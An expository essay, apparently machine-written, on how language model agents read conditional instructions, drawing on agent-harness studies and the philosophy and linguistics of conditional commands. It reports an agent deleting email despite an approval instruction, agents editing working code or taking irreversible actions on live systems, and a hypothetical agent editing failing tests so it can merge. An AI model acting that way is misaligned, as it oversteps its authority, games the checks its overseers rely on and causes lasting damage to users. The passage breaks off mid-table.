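# How language model agents interpret conditional and guarded instructions before acting

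## What a guarded instruction is and how an agent carries it out

A guarded instruction is a request with a condition that determines whether or when to carry it out, such as "call me if the train is late" or "don't send this until I've read it". People now also give such instructions to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to do things like edit files, send messages or issue refunds. When an agent misreads the condition or loses track of it, it takes a wrong action rather than just writing something wrong. Linguists and philosophers studied conditional sentences long before agents existed, and their distinctions help identify where an agent went wrong.

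Consider an instruction that a system administrator might type:

> Delete the log files older than 90 days unless they are on legal hold, and ask me if you can't tell.

Log files record what software does. A legal hold is an order, usually from a company's lawyers, to preserve documents that may matter in a lawsuit. A court can penalize the company for deleting a held file.

### The parts of an agent and of an instruction

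A language model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces text, some of which is tool calls that name an operation, such as deleting a file, and give its details. The software around the model, called the harness, runs these calls. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness sends a request, the model replies with text or tool calls, and the harness runs the calls, adds the results to the conversation and starts the next turn. For the log files, this could mean one turn to list the folder, another to look up the legal holds, and then a long run of deletions.

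In "ask me if you can't tell", the antecedent is the condition, "you can't tell", and the consequent is what to do when the condition holds, "ask me". A guard is any condition that must hold before the agent may act, however it is worded. "Unless they are on legal hold" is a guard on deleting. "Older than 90 days" is also a guard, even though it looks like a description of the files, because the agent must keep a log from last week.

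A hedge is wording that softens an instruction, such as "maybe" or "could you". The administrator's sentence has none. "If possible" is usually a hedge too, so the word "if" is not a reliable sign of a guard.

### The words that carry a guard

English has several common ways to attach a guard. The paraphrases in this table are strict ones, and speakers often mean somewhat more.

| Wording | Example | Paraphrase |
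|---|---|---|
| if | Delete the file if it is older than 90 days. | Over 90 days old: delete it. The order does not cover younger files. |
| only if | Delete the file only if it is older than 90 days. | 90 days old or younger: do not delete it. |
| unless | Delete the file unless it is on legal hold. | No hold: delete it. Hold: normally, leave it. |
| until | Don't delete the file until the lawsuit ends. | While the lawsuit goes on, do not delete it. |
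| before | Back up the file before you delete it. | No backup yet: do not delete it. |
| after I approve | Delete the files after I approve the list. | Show me the list and wait; delete nothing without my yes. |

"If" and "only if" are easy to confuse, but they cover opposite cases. A speaker who says "delete the files if they are old" is ordering the agent to delete the old files. If the speaker says "only if" instead, they are forbidding the agent to delete newer files, and strictly leaving open whether the old ones should be deleted.

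The time words add another difficulty, because the right answer can change while the agent is working. A lawsuit that was active on Monday may be over by Friday. "After I approve" also differs from "if it is older than 90 days" because the agent can check a file's age itself, but a person has to give approval.

### From the sentence to the hundredth file

Suppose the folder holds 400 files. The agent must first identify the sentence's order to delete, the exception to that order, and the separate order to ask.

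The agent then has to decide what each condition covers. "They" in "unless they are on legal hold" could mean each file or the whole batch, and if it means the batch, one held file would exempt all 400. Nearly everyone would read it as each file. The scope of "if you can't tell" is less clear. It surely covers doubt about a legal hold, but a corrupted date would leave a file's age in doubt, and a careful assistant would probably ask about that too.

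The agent then gathers the facts. The file system records when each file was created and when it was last changed, and the agent has to choose which date to use. Holds are recorded outside the file, perhaps in a legal department register that the agent has to find and open. If a file does not appear there, either no hold exists or the register is out of date.

The agent can only now choose whether to delete the file, keep it, or ask. It should delete a 200-day-old file that clearly falls outside every hold, and keep the file if the register lists it. If the only entry in the register is "all billing records from the spring" and the file is named after a server that handles billing among other things, the agent should ask. It should keep a 30-day-old file whether or not a hold covers it, so it doesn't need to check the register.

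The agent has to do all this as reliably on the hundredth file as on the first. By then, the results of many tool calls separate it from the administrator's instruction. When the conversation grows too long, many harnesses replace the earlier part with a summary (a step called compaction), and the summary can omit a guard. This happened in 2026, when an agent running on the open-source harness OpenClaw deleted a user's email despite an instruction to wait for approval.

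An error at any of these steps can cause the agent to delete a file it should have kept. The deletion alone does not show whether the agent misread "unless", never opened the register, or had lost the instruction by file 100.

### Where the guards come from

The administrator's sentence is a small part of what the model receives. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six sources of instructions for a coding agent: the harness's built-in defaults, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tool descriptions, skill descriptions, project files and the user's request. Different people write these texts and may never have seen what the others wrote.

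Paixão and colleagues captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In the latest release of each agent, the user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of the request. The test exaggerates the imbalance, since the prompt was a fixed string of 21 characters and the working folder was empty. But the captured requests ran from 29,387 to 124,873 characters, so even the log-file instruction, at 100 characters, would make up only about a third of one percent of the smallest. Tool definitions took up 77.4% of the request in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 18.9% in Google's Gemini CLI.

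Much of this text consists of rules, and some of the rules have guards. For a long run of releases, Claude Code's request contained the line "DO NOT ADD ANY COMMENTS unless asked", which refers to comments in program code. Paixão and colleagues found it in 186 of 493 captures. Another guard appears in the 19,290-character description of a Claude Code tool that sets several agents to work together. It restricts the tool to cases where the user explicitly requests such teamwork, but users are unlikely to look for it in a tool description.

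Barbaste and colleagues quote more examples. Claude Code's prompt includes the instruction "NEVER commit changes unless the user explicitly asks you to" (committing records changes in a project's history) and allows emojis only on explicit request. Mistral Vibe's prompt forbids editing a file that the model has not read in the current session.

Without a check in code, a guarded instruction works only if the model follows it. In OpenCode, an open-source agent, the editing tool returns an error if the model edits a file without reading it first, according to the tool's description. Barbaste and colleagues looked for this check in the tool's code and found none, so the guard depended on the model following the description.

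The makers of agents can also change the guards they write without the user noticing. In April 2026, every prompt in the study that mentioned commits forbade the agent to commit on its own initiative. By July, Mistral Vibe's makers had dropped the ban and added instructions on how to commit, and the newest prompts for OpenAI's Codex no longer mentioned commits.

Software projects add guards of their own, mostly in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that agents read when they start work. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active projects in October 2026 and found at least one of these files in 26.3% of them. Of the projects with such files, 98.2% state at least one rule, 77.8% prohibit something, 54.7% tie a rule to a moment in the work and 53.7% state an exception. These percentages are approximate because language models did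 the labelling, and a human reviewer who checked 60 statements often disagreed with them about topics, though less often about what counts as a rule. Even so, guards are clearly common in these files. Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, had already listed "conditional" among five writing styles in AGENTS.md files, with the example "If you need to use reflection, use ReflectionUtils APIs" (reflection lets a program inspect its own structure).

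Zarzycki also found that 74.0% of directives give no reason. This seems especially important for guards. The words "on legal hold" don't settle whether an agent may delete a compressed copy of a held file, but knowing why held files must be kept would help the agent decide. Zarzycki notes that it is still an open question whether reasons change what agents do.

A skill is a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs it, so even starting a skill depends on a guard. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) examined 180 skills. All of them state their scope and the conditions for using them, and 68% set out a sequence of steps or branches, many of them with conditional logic.

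Many guards were probably added after earlier failures. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises a study of 7,310 rules and a survey of 99 practitioners, in which developers reported that they changed rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. Rules accumulate as a result. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 snapshots of project files, an average of 24 per snapshot. An agent that starts on the log files may therefore already have a couple of dozen other rules to follow, not counting those from the harness.

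### Over-triggering and under-triggering

An agent over-triggers when it acts on an instruction whose condition is not met, and under-triggers when it fails to act on one whose condition is met. Deleting a log that is on hold is over-triggering, and keeping a 200-day-old log that is not on hold is under-triggering. If an agent asks about a log that clearly qualifies for deletion, it makes both errors at once, because it over-triggers on "ask me" and under-triggers on "delete".

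Both errors occur in real agents. Paixão and colleagues quote the title of a change to Gemini CLI, "Fix issue where Gemini CLI can make changes when simply asked a question". The clearest measurements come from *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 200 reports of software bugs that someone had already fixed. A request to fix a bug has an unspoken guard, that the bug still exists, so the agents should have left the code alone. But five models from early 2026 changed working code in 35 to 65% of cases.

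The researchers then stated the guard explicitly in the prompt, telling the agent to reproduce the bug first, then fix it or abstain if there was nothing to fix. Correct abstention rose from 65.0% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug without mentioning abstention made no real difference for Sonnet and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's rate to 47.5%. It seems that the agents had to be told that doing nothing could count as success.

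The same prompt also made the agents more likely to hold back when they should have acted. On 150 bugs that an earlier patch had fixed only partly or wrongly, the share of cases in which the agent wrongly held back rose from 70.7% to 81.3% for Sonnet and from 77.3% to 93.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. The success rate on ordinary bugs that nobody had touched did not fall. The added guard thus worked where the facts were plain, but pushed the agents toward inaction where a half-finished repair made the facts unclear. A test that included only bugs already fixed would have shown only the improvement.

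Huang and colleagues tested more broadly, with 12 models on 60 coding tasks that had 25 to 35 rules each. The models followed conditional rules 79.7% of the time, against 76.0% for plain commands and prohibitions. The conditional figure probably reflects under-triggering more than over-triggering, because the scoring leaves out rules that a task gave no occasion to apply. Across all kinds of rule, 77.1% of the failures came from doing too little. This is largely because most rules demanded an action, since those rules failed only slightly more often (23.8%) than rules that forbid or limit one (20.8%). A language model judged most of the results, and a different judge often disagreed with it, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

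### When the action cannot be undone

The two errors are rarely equally harmful. A log file kept a week too long takes up disk space, and the administrator can delete it later, but a held file that the agent has erased may be impossible to recover.

Let *p* be the probability that a file is on hold, *C* the loss from wrongly deleting it and *c* the loss from wrongly keeping it. If the agent cannot ask, deleting has the lower expected loss only when *pC* < (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* < *c*/(*c* + *C*). If a wrong deletion is 999 times as bad as a wrong retention, the agent should delete only when the chance of a hold is below one in a thousand, so knowing that the file is probably not on hold is not enough. If the agent can ask, it should do so whenever the loss from asking is smaller than both the expected loss from deleting and the expected loss from keeping.

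Some agent developers write this reasoning into their prompts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a safety prompt that lets the agent take local, reversible actions freely but requires confirmation for destructive ones, the first listed being file deletion. The prompt includes the reason: "The cost of pausing to confirm is low", while an unwanted action can do a lot of damage.

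Harnesses can also require the confirmation themselves. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes approval modes ranging from confirmation of every action to full autonomy, and reports a trend in practice toward autonomy. At the autonomous end, only the agent's own judgment can prevent an instruction from causing an irreversible side effect. The paper cites irreversible actions that agents, including Replit's agent, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Cursor, have already taken on live systems.

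In other settings, under-triggering is the worse error. If the instruction is "page the engineer on duty if the server stops responding", a false alarm deprives someone of a few minutes of sleep, while a missed outage can leave customers without service all night. Under-triggering can be the worse error even with log files. If a privacy rule requires the company to erase personal data after 90 days, an agent that keeps every doubtful file and never asks about it is breaking that rule.

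## What a conditional command asks for when its condition is true, false or unknown

Suppose an agent is told to delete old logs that are not on legal hold. If it finds a 200-day-old log that is on hold and keeps it, it has done the right thing, but philosophers disagree about whether it has obeyed the order or whether the order did not apply to that log. The answer matters for judging an agent that does nothing or one that tampers with the condition.

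### Two ways to read "if A, do B"

The material reading is named after the material conditional, the "if" taught in introductory logic courses. The material conditional "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it amounts to "not A, or B". On this reading, a speaker who says "if A, do B" is ordering the hearer to make "not A, or B" true. Parsons (2015), in *Imperative conditionals*, discusses the order "Attack at dawn if the weather is fine!" On the material reading, this order rules out only one of four possible outcomes, a fine morning without an attack.

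On the restricted reading, the speaker orders B for the case where A holds and orders nothing otherwise. Some bets work like this. If someone says "if the die lands on an odd number, I bet you five dollars it's a five" and the die lands on four, the bet is off and nobody pays. Parsons borrows a similar picture for commands from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which the hearer receives a sealed envelope marked "To be opened in the event that the weather is fine", and the note inside reads "Attack at dawn".

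The two readings give the same result on fine mornings. On a rainy morning, soldiers who stay in bed have complied with the order under the material reading, but under the restricted reading they had nothing to comply with. Dummett seems to have been drawn to both ideas, since *Imperatives, Logic of* (Vranas, 2010) cites a 1959 essay by Dummett for the view that "if it rains, run" is satisfied on a dry day.

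### Making the condition false

Under the material reading, the hearer can obey by making A false. "Delete the old logs unless they are on legal hold" would mean "see to it that each old log is either on hold or deleted". An agent could then comply by adding all the old logs to the register of holds, which no administrator would accept.

Reading a conditional command as a material conditional misses what Parsons calls the asymmetry of conditional commands. A commander who orders "Attack if the weather is fine!" wants the attack to depend on the weather, not the weather on the attack. But a material conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive, so on this reading the order also means "Let the weather not be fine if you do not attack!"

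This might sound odd only because soldiers can't control the weather, so Parsons tries a case where the hearer partly controls both sides, comparing "Run if you see the tiger!" with "See the tiger only if you run!" Both orders rule out seeing the tiger without running, but the first requires the hearer to match their running to whether they see the tiger, and the second requires the reverse. Parsons is not sure that the argument is decisive. It seems more pressing for agents than for soldiers, because an agent with write access to the register can change the facts that its guard depends on.

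A defender could also say that "if" expresses a stronger connection than the material conditional does. Parsons answers with the example of a soldier who is ordered to attack if the weather is fine, sees that rain is certain and takes a powerful sleeping pill. With a stronger "if", "you will attack if the weather is fine" is false, because the soldier would sleep even if the weather were fine. This implies that the soldier disobeyed the order, which is intuitively wrong.

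An agent can also make a condition false without evading the instruction. The administrator also said "ask me if you can't tell". An agent that opens the register and finds the answer has made "you can't tell" false, and the administrator will be glad. This differs from inventing holds because the two conditions have different purposes, which neither reading takes into account.

### Making the condition true

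Conversely, an agent might make A true so that it is allowed to do B. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to merge a change (add it to the main version of a program) if the tests pass. The tests fail, so the agent edits them until they pass and then merges the change. A later section covers experiments on agents that alter conditions.

On the material reading, the developer's order means "the tests do not pass, or you merge". This was already true before the agent's edit, and it is still true after the edit and the merge, so the agent complied throughout. On the restricted reading, the order did not apply until the edit made the tests pass, and the agent then followed it by merging. So the agent did not disobey on either reading, provided "the tests pass" refers to whatever tests exist at the moment of merging.

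But neither reading gives the agent a reason to edit the tests. When the tests fail, the agent has nothing left to do under this order. An agent that edits them treats the condition as an obstacle to the goal of merging, as if the developer had said "get this merged, and the tests have to pass".

The asymmetry argument doesn't settle the matter, because Parsons holds that "run if you see the tiger" leaves it up to the hearer what to see. Similarly, "merge if the tests pass" leaves open whether the agent makes them pass. That seems right, since repairing the program also makes the tests pass and is usually what the developer hopes for. The best explanation of the fault is probably that "the tests pass" was short for "the tests, as they stand, pass", because the developer relies on them as evidence that the program works. On the restricted reading, the order to merge then never came into force,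 and the agent merged without instruction. The material reading still doesn't explain the fault. The original tests fail, so "not A" is true and the agent counts as compliant whatever it merges.

### Satisfied, violated and avoided

*New Foundations for Imperative Logic I* (Vranas, 2008) builds the restricted reading into a logic with three outcomes instead of two. The command "if A, do B" is satisfied when A and B are both true, violated when A is true and B is false, and avoided when A is false. For example, "If you love me, kiss me" is avoided if you don't love the speaker, whether or not you kiss them. The material reading counts the avoided cases as satisfied.

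The administrator's sentence contains an order to delete and an order to ask. Most people would also take it to forbid deleting held files, so the table includes that ban as a third command. Each row describes one log file.

| The file | What the agent does | Delete it if it is over 90 days old and not on hold | Don't delete it if it is on hold | Ask if you can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days old, clearly not on hold | Deletes it | Satisfied | Avoided | Avoided |
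| 200 days old, clearly not on hold | Keeps it | Violated | Avoided | Avoided |
| 200 days old, clearly on hold | Keeps it | Avoided | Satisfied | Avoided |
| 200 days old, clearly on hold | Deletes it | Avoided | Violated | Avoided |
| 200 days old, register unclear, in fact on hold | Deletes it without asking | Avoided | Violated | Violated |
| 200 days old, register unclear, in fact not on hold | Deletes it without asking | Satisfied | Avoided | Violated |
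| 30 days old, clearly not on hold | Deletes it | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

An avoided command is neither disobeyed nor obeyed. The agent has not failed to do anything the speaker ordered, but it could have behaved the same way without reading the command. Other logicians have called such commands "inapplicable" or "void", which may be clearer, because "avoided" can suggest that the hearer dodged something.

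The last row shows that "avoided" does not mean "allowed". The agent has deleted a month-old log without breaking any of the three commands, but the administrator would be right to object. Either the sentence also bans deleting newer files, or the agent needed permission and had none.

The difference between satisfied and avoided commands also affects an agent's score. Suppose all 400 logs in the folder are old, 380 are on hold, and the agent does nothing. Its compliance rate with the order to delete is 95% if avoided cases count as compliance, but 0% if they are left out, because it deleted none of the 20 files the order covered. Huang and colleagues in effect left avoided cases out when they skipped rules that a task never triggered.

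Vranas also uses the three outcomes to explain how conditional commands conflict. A person who doesn't sing violates neither "if you sing, dance" nor "if you sing, don't dance", but a person who sings can't obey both. Vranas calls the two commands conditionally inconsistent. An agent that takes rules from several people can easily end up with such a pair. One file might contain an instruction to delete logs older than 90 days, and another an instruction to archive them and never delete them. The agent could comply with both until a log was more than 90 days old.

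### How the if-clause does its work

Vranas's scheme sorts the outcomes but does not explain how the words produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* describes an influential idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed that in "Usually, if Mary visits, she brings her dog", the if-clause restricts "usually" to the occasions when Mary visits. The linguist Angelika Kratzer extended this to all conditionals. Where a sentence has no word like "usually" or "must" for the if-clause to restrict, Kratzer assumes an unpronounced one. The entry treats that assumption as controversial for ordinary statements.

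Magdalena Kaufmann, who earlier published as Magdalena Schwager, and Stefan Kaufmann apply the idea to commands. In their analysis, which Kaufmann and Kaufmann (2021), in *Iffy Endorsements*, defend against rivals, "take an apple" contains a silent word much like "should". For "if the log is not on hold, delete it", the interpretation goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with the possibilities that the relevant facts leave open.
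2. Use the if-clause to discard those in which the log is on hold.
3. Rank the remaining possibilities by the goals that matter, such as freeing disk space.
4. The command means that the agent deletes the log in all of the best ones.

A speaker may use an imperative only under further conditions, which explain why "take an apple" can't merely report someone else's rule, as "you should take an apple" can. The Kaufmanns also predict a difference in what a speaker can say next. "If you want to do semantics, you have to study logic. So don't even think about it" is coherent advice, but it sounds odd with "study logic" in place of "you have to study logic". A speaker who uses the imperative seems to treat the conditional course of action as one they can endorse, while "have to" can introduce a drawback.

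Charlow (2010), in *Restricting and Embedding Imperatives*, objects to treating a command as a statement of what the hearer should do, because a command creates an obligation, whereas a true statement of that kind describes one that already exists. Roberts, in *Conditional plans and imperatives*, adds that if "Take the A-train" were such a statement, one might expect people to answer "That's false!", but nobody does.

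Charlow's own account starts from the linguist Paul Portner's proposal that a command adds an item to the hearer's to-do list. "Shut the window" adds shutting the window. "If the temperature drops, shut the window" is harder to explain this way. If the item goes on the list only once the temperature drops, the theory doesn't account for the conditional obligation the hearer is under from the moment of the command. If the item is "the temperature does not drop, or you shut the window", the theory gives the command the material reading again. Charlow's solution is to give the hearer a different list for each body of information they might have. The command adds "shut the window" to every list the hearer would have if they knew the temperature was dropping, and doesn't change the other lists. The if-clause thus restricts the force of the command, and no silent "should" is needed. Roberts objects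 that this account has trouble with commands inside reported speech, because a person who reports an order is not giving it.

Parsons reaches a related view by considering how complex real commands can be. Parsons treats the content of a command as a function that takes the circumstances as input and returns what would count as compliance. For "attack if the weather is fine", a fine day returns "you attack" and any other day returns something trivially true. Pairing one condition with one action would be too simple, because "attack if and only if the weather is fine" covers both kinds of weather, and a speaker can add "otherwise" and further conditions without limit. Parsons also suggests, more boldly, that a conditional command constrains the hearer's beliefs and intentions together. The soldier may believe that the weather is not fine or intend to attack, and is at fault for doing neither.

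*Compliance and Command III* (Fine, 2024) says that commands are complied with by plans, which assign an action to each situation. Fine imagines giving a robot information and instructions from which it has to work out what to do. Plans matter because two commands can allow the same actions in every situation and still differ. Compare "take an umbrella if it rains and a parasol if it's sunny, or else a coat if it rains and a hat if it's sunny" with "take an umbrella if it rains and a hat if it's sunny, or else a coat if it rains and a parasol if it's sunny." Both allow an umbrella or a coat in the rain and a parasol or a hat in the sun, but someone packing for the day would need to pack a different pair for each command.

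Fine uses truthmaker semantics, which gives the meaning of a sentence by the particular states that make it true. This lets Fine block an inference called strengthening the antecedent. A speaker may say "if it rains, take an umbrella" without wanting the hearer to take one if it rains and there is a strong wind. But "it rains" is logically equivalent to "it rains, or it rains and there is a strong wind". Substituting the second for the first, then splitting the "or" into two commands, would produce the unwanted command. Fine allows the split but not the substitution, because the two antecedents have different truthmakers.

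Vranas, by contrast, gives a case where strengthening the condition seems valid. "If your test score is at least 600, apply" does appear to imply "if your test score is at least 700, apply". Both intuitions are useful for the log files. The order to delete logs older than 90 days surely covers a log that is 180 days old. It is much less certain that the order covers a 180-day-old log that an investigator asked about this morning, even if nobody has put that log on hold yet. Fine's default is safer for an agent, although Fine offers it as a tidy system for reasoning with commands, not as a description of what speakers mean.

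The accounts also differ about commands whose condition never comes true. Suppose an agent is told to page an engineer if the server stops responding, but it loses the instruction, and the server runs all night without a problem. Vranas would class the command as avoided. Fine suggests, without insisting on it, a richer view on which a command first requires the hearer to adopt a plan and be ready to act on it. On this view, the agent fell short by losing the instruction, even though it never needed to page anyone.

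### When the agent does not know whether the condition holds

Fine distinguishes an objective reading of the condition, on which "if the log is not on hold" concerns the actual state of the log, from a subjective reading, on which it concerns what the agent knows. Fine points out that a command is little use as a guide to action when its condition may be true without the agent knowing it, as with an order to thank the gods if some unsettled mathematical hypothesis is true.

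*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) presents a puzzle about this situation. Ten miners are trapped, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one.

| What the rescuers do | Survivors if all ten are in A | Survivors if all ten are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbag A | 10 | 0 |
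| Sandbag B | 0 | 10 |
| Leave both open | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, five would die on average if the rescuers blocked one, and one would die if they left both open. But it also seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so by ordinary logic the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the claim that they ought to block neither.

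Kolodny and MacFarlane reject the idea that "ought" always means what is best given all the facts. The rescuers should leave both shafts open, even though they know this is not the best choice given all the facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane also reject the idea that "ought" depends only on what the person acting knows. An adviser who has found out where the miners are can correct the rescuers by saying "No, you ought to block shaft A", even though this does not follow from what the rescuers knew.

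In Kolodny and MacFarlane's solution, what one ought to do depends on a body of information, and changing that information can change which options are best. "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true because blocking A is best if one supposes that they are there. If the miners are in A but nobody knows it, that fact does not make it true that the rescuers ought to block A. They therefore deny that modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", is universally valid, but they argue that most everyday uses of it are still acceptable.

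Charlow restates the puzzle as three commands: "If they're in A, block A!", "If they're in B, block B!" and "Don't block either shaft!" Together they sound like sensible advice, but on the material reading a rescuer could obey all three only if the miners were in neither shaft, which is impossible. This counts against the material reading even where no one can tamper with the condition, though Charlow notes that some people dispute the intuition. Charlow uses the separate to-do lists to reconcile the corresponding statements about what the rescuers must or may do. "If they're in A, we must block A" depends on the list for rescuers who know that the miners are in A, while "we may leave both shafts open" depends on the list for rescuers who don't know where they are. The command "Don't block either shaft!" is harder to explain this way, because a command without an if-clause goes on every list.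 It seems to need an unspoken "as long as you don't know where they are".

Philosophers still disagree about whether to keep modus ponens. Some keep it and blame other assumptions about what follows from what. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) gives it up and makes "ought" depend on how the context divides the possibilities. Schwarz, in *Should you rescue the miners?*, objects that many of the proposed solutions wrongly predict that the rescuers ought to save all ten miners. That would be the best outcome, but the rescuers know of no action that would guarantee it. In a footnote, Kolodny and MacFarlane suggest avoiding this problem by counting something as what one ought to do only if one can knowingly choose an action that ensures it.

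In the log-file example, following "ask me if you can't tell" corresponds to leaving both shafts open. Asking is never the best choice given all the facts, since an agent that knew whether a log was on hold would have no reason to ask, but it can be the right choice for an agent that doesn't know. An agent that reasons "the log is either on hold or not, so I should either keep it or delete it, and it's probably not on hold" makes the mistake that the puzzle illustrates. Kolodny and MacFarlane give the similar case of a driver at a blind intersection on a country road, who ought to slow down even though there is very probably no car coming.

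## When "if" is heard as "only if"

Strictly, "if A, do B" leaves open what to do when A is false, but people often take it to mean that they shouldn't do B in that case. The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described this kind of inference in 1971 with the example "If you mow the lawn, I will give you five dollars". Most hearers conclude that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn, although the speaker hasn't said so. Geis and Zwicky called this conditional perfection, because the hearer "perfects" an "if" into an "if and only if".

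The two readings differ in only one case, where the hearer leaves the lawn unmowed and the speaker pays anyway.

| Hearer mows the lawn | Speaker pays | "If" | "If and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | No | False | False |
| No | Yes | True | False |
| No | No | True | True |

Perfection doesn't seem to be part of the meaning of "if", because context can block it. Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, point out that the inference disappears if the speaker has just offered five dollars for tidying a room as well. They also quote "If this cactus grows native to Idaho, then it's not an Astrophytum", from which nobody concludes that every cactus from elsewhere is an Astrophytum.

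### Hearing a conditional as a complete answer

The linguist Kai von Fintel suggested in 2001 that hearers perfect a conditional when they take it as a complete answer to a question. If a doctor asks what Lucy drank last night and Lucy says "two glasses of wine", the doctor assumes that there was no whisky. For the lawn, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The hearer wants to know how to earn five dollars and takes the speaker's sentence as the full answer.
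2. If the speaker believed that washing the car would also earn five dollars, they would have mentioned it.
3. The speaker knows what they are willing to pay for, so washing the car won't earn five dollars.
4. The same goes for every alternative to mowing, including doing nothing, so without mowing there is no money.

A rival proposal from the linguist Laurence Horn starts from a simpler sentence the speaker could have said, "I'll give you five dollars no matter what". The speaker chose not to say this, so there must be some way to miss out on the money. But mowing may still not be the only way to get it, so Horn's proposal explains something weaker than perfection.

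Cariani and Rips tested von Fintel's idea on college students, with 32 or 33 in each experiment. In a typical item, John has taken a test, "you" ask Mary about it, and she replies, "If John understood Chapter 5, then John did well on the test." The students had to assume that John did well and judge whether Mary's statement implied that he understood Chapter 5. This follows only on the perfected reading, since John might have done well by guessing. For other items, the students had to assume that John had not understood the chapter and judge whether Mary's statement implied that he did badly. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers gave the students more reason to treat Mary's answer as complete.

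| What the students read besides Mary's conditional | Did they perfect it? |
|---|---|
| A question about whether John did well | No |
| A question asking for all the ways John could have done well | No, even among students who remembered the question |
| The same question, and a note that Mary knows all the ways and is willing to share them | Slightly, and only in one direction |
| The same question, and Mary's remark "Here are ALL of them" | Yes |
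| The same question, and Mary's remark that this was the only way | Yes |

These results support half of von Fintel's account. The students drew the perfected conclusion once they believed that the answer was complete, but a question alone didn't make them believe it. In a follow-up, they judged that Mary had mentioned all the ways on only 14.5% of trials, even though they had read that Mary knew them all. In the first experiment, students accepted fewer inferences when the item named the alternatives, such as two brands of fertilizer (68%), than when it didn't (81%), so their doubts probably didn't arise because nobody could list every way to do well on a test.

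Earlier studies had found that people readily hear "if" as "only if" in promises and threats, so Cariani and Rips left these out of their experiments. Their results therefore don't show that this reading is rare.

Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, used a different task and found a clear effect of the question. Participants watched a video in which Mary pressed three colored buttons and heard an animal sound from each through headphones. Someone then asked Mary a question, and she always answered, "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." Participants guessed whether the orange button also played a dog sound, answering "yes", "no" or "can't tell". "Can't tell" fits the strict reading, and "no" fits the perfected one.

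When the question was which button would play a dog sound, 65% of the answers were "no". The figure fell to 29% when the question was what would happen if one pressed the buttons, and to 22% when it was about the blue button alone. What Mary knew mattered just as much. With the "which button" question, participants answered "no" 72% of the time if Mary had tried all three buttons, but 21% if Mary had skipped the orange one. (All these figures leave out the rare "yes" answers.)

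Evcen and colleagues suggest that guessing about a button is closer to ordinary conversation than judging what a statement implies. That seems plausible, since the word "imply" may have prompted the students to think like logicians. But the two studies differ in several ways, so it is uncertain why their results conflict.

The purpose of the sentence also matters. In *Discourse conditions for conditional perfection*, Boukendour argues that hearers reliably perfect promises and threats, sometimes perfect statements of fact, and don't perfect advice. For example, the advice "If you work hard, you'll succeed" doesn't rule out succeeding by luck. On this account, hearers perfect a conditional only when they expect a complete list of conditions and think the speaker can give one. A promise meets both requirements because the speaker controls the outcome and the hearer needs to know the terms.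 In a small, informal check, Bo is asked "Why would I make you coffee?" and promises a cookie in return. Eleven of 14 people inferred that without coffee there was no cookie, although nobody had asked Bo how to get one.

### Which reading comes first

If perfection is an extra inference, it should take extra effort, because a hearer would first understand the strict meaning and then add to it. *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* describes Noveck and colleagues' argument that the evidence shows no such effort. Evcen and Barner, in *Already Perfect*, go further and conclude that hearers start with the perfected reading and fall back on the strict one if they have to. Their participants judged sentences against pictures, and strict answers took longer than perfected ones. When participants also had to remember a pattern of dots, they gave more perfected answers and fewer strict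 ones.

The memory result is less secure than the timing result. Evcen and Barner's *Conditional inferences are derived without delay* reports that 92% of answers under memory load treated "if" as "only if", but a heavy load had the same effect as a light one. The evidence that load matters comes from comparing these 90 participants with a separate group of 45 who had no memory task. Some independent support comes from past studies, noted in Evcen and Barner's *Preschoolers Compute Literal and Pragmatic Meanings of Conditionals with Contextual Support*, in which children aged 7 to 12 struggled to reach the strict reading of "if".

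Von Fintel's explanation is compatible with hearers starting from the perfected reading. They may assume by default that a speaker knows the whole answer and has given it, then drop that assumption when they learn, for example, that Mary never pressed the orange button.

### "Unless"

Logic textbooks often treat "unless" as "if not", but people hear a difference. Nadathur and Lassiter, in *Unless*, showed 155 people pictures of red and blue marbles, some with dots, and asked whether sentences about them were true. Two of the sentences were "Every marble has a dot if it is not blue" and "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue". In the pictures for these sentences, every red marble had a dot, so the "if not" sentence was always strictly true. The researchers varied how many blue marbles had dots. (They also swapped the colors at random.)

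| Blue marbles with dots | Accepted "if it is not blue" | Accepted "unless it is blue" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| 20% | 67.0% | 41.3% |
| 40% | 78.5% | 46.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 49.1% |
| 80% | 79.0% | 66.0% |
| All | 66.7% | 14.7% |

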